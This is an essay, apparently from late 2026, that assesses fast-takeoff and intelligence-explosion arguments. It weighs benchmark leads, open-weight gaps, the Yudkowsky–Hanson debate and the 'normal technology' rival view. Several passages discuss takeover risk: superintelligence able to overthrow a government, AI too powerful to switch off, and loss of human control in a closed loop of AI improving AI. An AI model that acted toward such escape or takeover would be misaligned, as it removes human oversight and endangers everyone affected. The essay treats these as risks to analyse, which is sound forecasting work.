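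On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on the index. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named the two models as joint leaders.

We can't infer much about who is ahead from differences this small. Epoch AI's score for GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169 between two of its publications, a bigger change than most of the leads. The order also depends on the test. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, but judged it bad at software engineering.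 Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted that it was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index. A takeoff would depend on skill at AI research, which overall scores measure only roughly. Hong gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard for an employee.

Open-weight models are better evidence against a local takeoff, because anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. The gap in cyber capabilities is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

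A model that is some months behind the leading ones is still very capable. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used published security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

### What the companies keep secret

To explain why leading projects might not publish, Yudkowsky mentioned hedge funds, which guard their trading methods, and the physicist Leo Szilard, who did not immediately tell the world about nuclear chain reactions. Today's AI companies are much less secretive than Szilard was. They announce what they are trying to build, publish their test scores and sell access to their models. But they withhold the weights of their best models, many of their training methods, and some models entirely.

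Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model that it had made safe for general use, and as more capable than any model it had made generally available. That wording leaves open the possibility that it had stronger models that weren't generally available. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system from the organisation PSI later that year used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. So a model that the public couldn't use was already producing new science, but Anthropic wasn't hiding its existence.

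This partial secrecy weakens the evidence from public scores, which compare only released models. Two companies could tie on the index while one was months ahead internally. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report on the company's research speed make such a lead harder for outsiders to detect. Still, if secrets kept rivals from catching up for years, open-weight models would be much further behind than four months. Secrecy seems to keep a company ahead for months at most, whether rivals catch up by distillation, by hiring its staff or by making the same discoveries themselves.

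### Conditions that need an explosion first

Nobody can yet judge the claim that one unshared algorithm will make an AI's self-improvement self-sustaining, because no AI has reached that point. Recent progress looks more like Hanson's thousands of small insights, since much of it came from better data rather than new designs. But many small improvements don't rule out a large one later.

Companies already spread models over enormous clusters and run many copies of them, which meets part of the condition about acting as one mind. But no one has tested whether a superhuman AI on that scale would pursue a single set of goals. Yudkowsky suspected that people who expect large minds to split into conflicting parts are picturing human groups. He argued that ant colonies and human brains avoid this problem because the ants share a genetic destiny and the neurons share a genome. Copies of one language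 model share their weights, which is a similar reason to expect cooperation, though copies with different instructions might still work against each other.

The late spike matters most because defenders of the local view can use it to dismiss all the evidence about close rivals. On their account, the lead becomes decisive only after the explosion starts, so they would expect a tie in November 2026.

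### What happens to a seven-day lead

Suppose two companies follow the same curve, on which ability grows in proportion to its square and reaches infinity after a year, but the second company starts seven days later. When the leader has d days left, its ability is 365/d times its starting level and its rival's is 365/(d + 7), so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1 + 7/d. The last column repeats the calculation for a lead of 120 days, about the gap between closed and open-weight models.

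| Time the leader has left | Leader's ability (start = 1) | Leader's advantage with a 7-day lead | Leader's advantage with a 120-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 1 | 1.02× | 1.3× |
| 70 days | 5.2 | 1.1× | 2.7× |
| 7 days | 52 | 2× | 18× |
| 1 day | 365 | 8× | 121× |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 169× | 2,881× |

The defence is mathematically sound. A company with a seven-day lead looks almost level with its rival for more than nine months, then pulls away within days. Close scores in 2026 therefore don't refute the claim about amplification.

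They don't support it either, and the example depends on some generous assumptions. The seven-day lead becomes large only when ability is doubling in days or hours. If training and testing made every doubling take at least 30 days, growth would eventually become exponential and the lead would stop widening at a factor of 2^(7/30), or about 1.2. A 120-day lead would stop at 16. In Chan and colleagues' projection, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. At that point, a seven-day lead amounts to a factor of about 1.4 and a four-month lead to about 23. On the newer, slower timescales, a project would need to be months ahead to gain a decisive lead.

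A small hardware advantage could also offset a short lead. If progress is proportional to the number of chips, a rival that starts seven days late needs only about 2 per cent more chips to reach the end of the curve at the same time as the leader. A rival could also draw level by stealing the leader's software with a week to go. However, a leader with a seven-day lead would have to protect its secrets only for the last few weeks. The four months open-weight developers need to catch up is not evidence that anyone could copy a secret that quickly.

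Defenders could make the claim testable by committing to a prediction now. If the leading company's software starts to double in less time than the company's lead over its nearest rival, and both companies have similar hardware and keep their secrets, the gap in ability should widen. If it didn't, the amplification claim would be refuted. With a lead of months, outsiders might see the gap widening well before the end. The June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that open-weight models had fallen slightly further behind since October 2025, but one slight change could have many causes.

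### A small group with a different kind of AI

Some advocates still assume a small project, but one that builds a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. Humans can do this, so he reasons that some algorithm can too, and he thinks its core is fairly simple. The human cortex looks to him like one learning algorithm repeated across the brain. Its design fits into a small genome, and the same design let people invent farming, science and rockets.

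Byrnes guesses that a human-level, brain-like AI could be trained on something like one gaming graphics card. Once the method first seemed relevant to general intelligence, he thinks superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research and arrive in zero to two years. Language models became capable quickly by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks this imitation also limits how far they can go. A brain-like AI would have to start from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, but little more to make it far better than any human.

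If Byrnes is right, the cost of training language models and the close race between OpenAI and Anthropic are both irrelevant. He boldly predicted that language models would stall, and expected to find out "quite soon" whether this was true, so his view looks less like a repair made to escape awkward evidence. Language models' progress in 2026 counts somewhat against him, though they still don't run large projects entirely by themselves.

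A greater difficulty is that one group would struggle to keep cheap AI to itself. Byrnes himself expects tens of thousands of people and organisations to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known, and thinks that the researchers working towards it mostly publish what they find. To remain the only project, the first group would have to finish before others learned the method. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* adds that any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough computing power for models the size of a human brain. Such a laboratory might then overtake a small group that had made the discovery. But the essay also suggests that leading laboratories won't risk new methods while language models keep improving with scale, which could give a small group some time before they compete with it.

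Byrnes's version of fast takeoff also has a more basic difference from the others, which is that it doesn't need AI to improve AI. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, most forecasters who expect a sharp takeoff from language models think that AI will get harder to improve but that the effort put into improving it will grow even faster. Byrnes thinks that the right kind of AI will be easy to improve, so a few people could do it. The takeoff would be nearly over before AI began to improve itself, though self-improvement might shorten what remained.

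He has therefore kept an auxiliary assumption and dropped half of the hard core. If his view counts as part of the same programme, then not every version of the programme includes the loop. It seems better to treat his view as a separate programme with a similar conclusion, since his takeoff comes from a discovery rather than from feedback.

### A large company in front

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has a single leader, but a large and rich one. The leader, a fictional American company called OpenBrain, uses its AIs to speed up its own research. A Chinese rival steals one of OpenBrain's models and stays only months behind.

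Byrnes guesses that once brain-like AI looks clearly relevant to general intelligence, it will need at most about 30 more person-years of research to become superintelligent. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. The idealised training cluster could run 520,000 copies, which would do the work of 2.2 million people and supply a million person-years in about five and a half months. With the 3,500 copies left after allowing for slower work, memory limits and other users, the same research would take nearly 70 years. A large leading project therefore depends much more on the revised hardware overhang than a small group does.

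This revision fits the evidence better than the original assumption, because the cost of training leading models has put them out of reach of small teams. It also changes what has to stay secret, since a company with giant data centres can't hide that it exists but can hide how good its newest model is, much as companies do now. The choice between the two revisions matters a great deal for governments, because they know where to look if *AI 2027* is roughly right, whereas if Byrnes is right, the project that matters could be running on a few ordinary graphics cards.

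Even in Yudkowsky's global scenario, most people would be left behind, because they can't install a new thinking algorithm in their brains. He compared them to countries that can stay poor indefinitely while the rest of the world gets rich, because their laws keep out foreign capital.

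## Which revisions left the core untouched

Since 2008, advocates of fast takeoff have changed almost everything around their two core claims: that an AI's thinking would go into building better AI, and that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate. An analyst can work out what each change removes from the view by applying only that change and checking whether both claims still hold. The early advocates also drew four conclusions: there would be an explosion, it would be fast, one project would win, and the world would have little warning. A change can leave both core claims intact and still require giving up one of these conclusions.

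| Original assumption | Revised version | Does reinvestment stand? | Do high returns stand? | Conclusion lost or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decades of spare hardware await the right program | Each training run leaves a cluster that can run many copies | Yes | Yes | Lack of warning, because weaker AIs use the cluster first |
| An AI can keep improving without new chips | Experiments compete for chips, but researchers find ways round the shortage | Yes | Only if those ways work | If they fail, the explosion on fixed chips and probably its speed |
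| A small gain near human ability brings a huge jump | Progress accelerates as AI takes over the last of AI research | Yes | Yes | Some of the lack of warning |
| One small, secret project gets far ahead | A large company leads close rivals | Yes | Yes, short of the most extreme returns | One winner |
| A program rewrites its own code | An automated laboratory trains new models | Yes, in a broader form | Yes | A takeoff within hours or days |
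| Takeoff lasts weeks or hours | Takeoff lasts months or a few years | Yes | Yes | Some of the speed and some of the lack of warning |

This supports the hypothesis that giving up the human-level threshold or the single project means losing some conclusions but leaves the core intact, while a severe compute bottleneck would undermine the core. The hypothesis mostly holds, but several of the rows are less clear-cut than they look.

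### The same returns on a longer timescale

Proponents can stretch the timescale from weeks to months without conceding that returns are lower than Yudkowsky thought. In Chan and colleagues' projection, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and the first nine together take about 17. If ideas never got harder to find, r would be infinite and each doubling would take half as long as the one before. Even with these returns, which Bostrom assumed in his most explosive example, all nine doublings would take about nine months.

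The length of the first round largely sets the timescale, and that round is long because a laboratory has to train and test its models. A program that edited its own code might have finished a round in minutes. The timescale is therefore longer mostly because a laboratory has replaced the program in the argument, and we can infer little about returns from it.

A chip shortage would have a similar effect. If it stretched the first doubling to a year, nine doublings would take almost four years. Each would still be shorter than the last, so both core claims would still hold. But a government could do a great deal in four years, and the takeoff might no longer count as fast, which an analyst who looked only at the core would miss.

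One revision keeps the word "fast" but applies it to technological progress instead of the AI's own improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, along with a rapid succession of hard-to-reverse decisions. Institutions could then fall behind even if the AI took a year or two to improve. But this forecast needs a high practical return to intelligence as well as a high research return, and the practical return is not part of the core.

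The move from program to laboratory also made the reinvestment claim less controversial. In 2008 it was bold to say that an AI's thinking would go into building better AI. Now AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, and even a sceptic like Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI. The claim has survived partly by becoming one that hardly anyone disputes, so nearly all the disagreement is now about returns.

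### Warning without a threshold

Christiano has argued for gradual progress for years and is still alarmed about takeoff, which shows how little the threshold contributed to that alarm. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thinks that pressing ahead as fast as possible has a 50 per cent chance of ending disastrously, and he wants companies to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up.

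Without the threshold, advocates lose a reason to expect no warning. If AI improves smoothly, people can watch it happen on tests and in the companies' own research. But they might still get little warning from the economy, which Christiano's old forecast ruled out. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one year. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output in the following year, the four-year doubling could not have come first.

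### The assumption that nobody gave up

Advocates have treated the assumption that computing power won't be a severe bottleneck differently from their other assumptions. When critics argued that experiments would need too many chips, Forethought replied that the shortage might not matter much, rather than accepting the bottleneck and showing that a software explosion could happen anyway. Judged by what advocates decline to revise, this assumption functions as part of the core.

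They have good reason to defend it, because a severe bottleneck could rule out an explosion on a fixed supply of chips at any realistic value of r. A second company catching up would not have that effect, nor would the absence of a jump near human ability, because neither changes how much software improves for a given amount of research. This is the strongest support for the hypothesis.

It still needs an amendment, because a mild bottleneck might allow a takeoff that is fast but not self-sustaining, and AI-designed chips might sustain a slow one. Only people who expect a takeoff that is both fast and self-sustaining on existing chips need the assumption.

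### Scoring the 2008 debate

Lakatos would not have been impressed that the core survived, since its holders can always protect it. He would have judged the view by its predictions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a forum study, scored both sides of the debate on theirs. To avoid cherry-picking, it used a single collection of about 700 pages, covering 2008 to 2013, and considered only predictions on which strong evidence had since come in. It compared the two views by how surprised a believer in each would have been by what happened.

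The last column below adds a judgement of which fast-takeoff claims each prediction bears on.

| Yudkowsky's side | The study's verdict | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky clearly right | None |
| AI will come before emulations of scanned brains | Yudkowsky ahead, but only slightly | None |
| AIs will find it hard to exchange what they have learned | Hanson clearly right | Local takeoff |
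| Improvements to one AI project will do little for others | Hanson clearly right | Local takeoff |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson right | Hardware overhang and compute bottleneck |
| A good enough design can do without most human knowledge | Too unclear to call | Local takeoff |
| A handful of big insights separate AI from human level | Hanson right, on one reading | Human-level threshold and local takeoff |

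The author concluded that Hanson probably did a little better, though a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a draw or a big win for Hanson. Hanson's clear wins all concern the protective belt. They count against the idea of one small project racing ahead with a secret design, but they don't show that the returns to reinvested thinking are low.

The revision about computing power comes closest to affecting the core. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. According to the study, the computing power that developers spent on training doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, and nearly all the important gains depended on it. If better algorithms had achieved as much on old machines, that would have been strong evidence for high returns to thinking alone.

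Yudkowsky later attributed the reliance on enormous computing power to researchers' limitations rather than to a basic fact about computer science. This protects his claim about algorithms by blaming the people who write them. Lakatos distrusted explanations offered after the event, as this one was, but it can be tested. If it is right, cleverer researchers, including AI ones, should find programs that do the same work on far less hardware.

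Some of the study's verdicts are open to dispute. The author counted the fact that people can combine two image-generating models by averaging their weights as evidence against Yudkowsky. But this works when the models share a design and training data, and Yudkowsky had allowed that AIs built to the same design by the same programmers might be able to share what they had learned, with a fair amount of work. Hanson was still right on the larger point that designs would converge and make sharing easier.

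The dispute over human knowledge is harder to settle. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much human knowledge. Language models then became the most general AI systems by learning from vast amounts of human writing. The author did not judge either man to be right, which seems fair.

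Yudkowsky also later recalled arguing that humans design cars without a special "Car Design Cortex", and claimed that general systems like GPT-3 had borne out this prediction. The author searched the collection for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" but did not find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it somewhere else, but a prediction that nobody can find earns no credit under a rule that requires public records.

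Readers also disagreed about the study. One reviewer compared the skill of writing things that later look like predictions to astrology, and suspected that the comparison may apply to any prediction people still argue about after the result is known. Another valued the exercise but thought the author had misread the evidence in several places, which the reviewer did not list. The author admitted to skimming parts of the collection and possibly missing important statements. With only seven topics and this much room for interpretation, a narrow win for Hanson is weak evidence about who was the better forecaster.

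### What the revisions predicted

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Lakatos, a prediction is new only if neither rival programmes nor conventional wisdom would have led people to expect it. By that standard, most of the revisions to the fast-takeoff view deserve little credit for new predictions. Advocates began writing about large companies with huge clusters after such companies had appeared. The revised overhang implies that AI labour will be plentiful from the start, which fits OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026. Patel notes that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. But anyone who had followed the price of running AI might have expected heavy use.

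The best candidate is the new threshold, the automation of AI research. It implies that research will speed up while AI is still bad at many ordinary jobs and people are still involved. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, largely because of AI, fits this well. But a very good tool might also produce a twofold speed-up, so the finding doesn't yet distinguish the fast-takeoff view from less dramatic ones.

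Advocates have made bolder, dated predictions, and some are not doing well. *AI 2027* forecast how long a task AI could complete. Naam compared this forecast with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and found that the forecast task length at an 80 per cent success rate was 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. That gap is almost seven doublings, or about two years at the current pace. It is hard to dismiss, even though records of messy work and timed tests measure different things.

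Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, did better with a 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, called his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". Their praise is more credible because they oppose the fast-takeoff view. They added that his predictions about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change, and that he had conceded this. Even the accurate predictions barely test the core, because someone could foresee rapid progress in language models without believing that AI would soon drive that progress.

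### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* much as Lakatos had criticized Marxism. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they argued that nobody can test a theory of how AI training works if it makes predictions only about superintelligence. They were not demanding evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, but objecting to the lack of predictions about earlier systems. They said that Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to foresee language models, or how easily developers could make them behave well, and had then insisted that their theory fitted the new evidence all along.

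Most of the essay concerns what AI will want, not how fast it will improve. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI alien preferences, and that today's friendly chatbots are poor evidence against this because developers trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues replied that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but they see no reason to think so without specific evidence.

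In the part of their argument that bears on takeoff, Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI can overpower humanity and a time after. They argue that engineers can test their safety methods only in the first period, and that the methods have to work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues ask why the line should be so sharp. They expect AI to pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft today, it is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to conquer the world. People could notice problems and fix them during that stage. They think this would fail only if AI went from weak to overwhelming in an instant.

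This last step is too strong. In Chan and colleagues' projection there is no sudden jump, but software quality rises about fiftyfold in the last six of the 17 months. A company that needed six months to find and fix a problem would be fixing it in a system it had long since replaced. So trial-and-error repair could fail without a sharp line if improvement became much faster than repair. The objection does show that the lack of warning depends on the speed of takeoff, and that defenders have to argue for that speed.

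A commenter on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the worrying behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. This is reasonable for a premise whose conditions have not yet been met. It would be more convincing if defenders said in advance how capable a system must be before the behaviour should appear.

Another reply is that both sides bear the burden of proof. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of science, liked to point out that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Some critics treat superintelligence like the black swan and assume that it is out of reach until somebody builds one. An advocate could equally assume that it is within reach until somebody proves that some obstacle blocks every possible design,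 and neither assumption should be accepted by default. This reply answers critics who demand a finished superintelligence, but not Barnett and colleagues, who asked only for predictions about earlier systems.

Lakatos would have rejected part of the charge, since he allowed scientists to shield a hard core. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thought a programme could be more or less scientific, and that this could change as it succeeded or failed. He would have objected more to a long run without successful new predictions than to the shielding.

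For the claim about takeoff, the best reply is that people can measure r, and a value well below 1 would count against the core. Two of the three accusers, Erdil and Besiroglu, have studied the returns to research themselves. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil also gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Giving such an estimate would be odd if the claim had no testable content.

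Measuring r does not fully answer the charge, though. The existing estimates come from periods when people did most of the research. If the next estimate were 0.7, a defender could say that AIs will do better at research than people. That might be true, but saying it only after seeing the estimate would be the kind of repair Lakatos warned about.

Dates are easier to check, but they don't test the core claim. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. If AI still could not do all of AI research by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's forecast would be wrong, but we would not have learned what happens once it can.

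### The view that institutions set the pace

Lakatos judged programmes against their rivals, so the same sorting of revisions should also work for a rival to fast takeoff. The clearest rival holds that people and organisations, more than AI's abilities, determine how quickly the world changes. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expected the economic and social effects of AI to take decades, rejected fast takeoff, and saw no need for drastic policies to keep AI under control. They also thought the usual idea of superintelligence was incoherent.

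Narayanan and Kapoor, unlike most advocates of fast takeoff, have stated their core, which they described as a causal framework rather than a particular forecast. In this framework, a long chain of steps separates a new AI capability from its effects on society, the benefits and risks come from using AI rather than developing it, and people can intervene along the way. In 2025 they held that this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. Everything else, including the timeline of decades and the policy advice, belongs to the protective belt.

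They also noticed that many readers found the framework almost tautological, which makes it safe but not very informative, much like the reinvestment claim on the other side. Hardly anyone denies that a hospital has to adopt a new tool before its patients can benefit. People disagree about how long such steps take and whether a much smarter AI could shorten them.

The rival view has changed since then. In late 2025, O'Reilly quoted Narayanan as not expecting self-improving AI to be an exception to the usual slow spread of technology. By July 2026, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). This is a real concession, because the exception covers the event that fast-takeoff advocates predict. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly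 put everyone out of work.

In September, Narayanan went further and wrote that people could lose control in a fully closed loop of AI building AI. He thought it would be better to regulate that loop than to limit computing power. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a new research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They now call for dramatic changes to institutions, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. So they have kept their core, with an exception, and revised much of the belt.

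They have some evidence. Narayanan recalled that a year earlier, people expected software engineers' output to explode and the engineers to become obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Kapoor and colleagues also asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. That test covered only current models, so it is weak evidence about next year's, but they plan to repeat it regularly.

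Defenders of their position can also avoid refutation. Narayanan rightly distinguishes between automating tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. But each time AI reaches one of these stages, a defender can say that the important one comes next, just as a believer in the human-level threshold can keep moving the threshold. Narayanan drew these distinctions in September, and METR's November report suggests that Anthropic, at least, has since reached the stage of faster progress.

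The two cores are compatible. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the beliefs that AI will soon improve itself, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then rapidly transform the world. The core of the fast-takeoff view supports the first two. Kapoor and colleagues mainly dispute the third. In medicine, for example, they argue that superintelligence might find new drugs quickly but clinical trials would still take years. If a company's software improved a thousandfold during a single trial, both sides would be right about what they consider central.

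It is hard to say which programme is ahead. A burst of progress inside AI companies would be evidence for fast takeoff, but slow adoption elsewhere would not be evidence against it. The two sides make opposite predictions about the practical benefits of a superhuman AI, and nobody has such an AI to test.

### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

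Patel changed less than this suggests. He said that for a year and a half he had argued that AI's weak ability to learn makes it less useful at work, and he still thought AI was worse than people at almost everything. He once took this as a reason to expect a long wait. He now thinks AI can get good at AI research first, because so much of that research is easy to check, and that better AI at everything else will follow. The revised threshold lets him hold both beliefs. Someone who expected takeoff to begin at general human-level ability would have to see AI's failures at ordinary jobs as a sign that takeoff was still far off.

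Patel's forecast is also more aggressive than the models. He expects automated research to fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, about six years' worth, into one year. In Chan and colleagues' projection, the first year after full automation brings about 17 months' worth of software progress at today's pace. For his forecast to hold, Patel must assume a much larger research workforce at the start, much higher returns, or a later year, when the acceleration is already well under way.

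His main evidence was AI's rapid success in mathematics, which only modestly supports the fast-takeoff view because it doesn't show that AI was driving its own improvement. METR's report bears more directly on the core. Mowshowitz thought many people who changed their forecasts after it should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If he is right, the many new forecasts in November mainly show that people trusted METR more than they trusted the companies.
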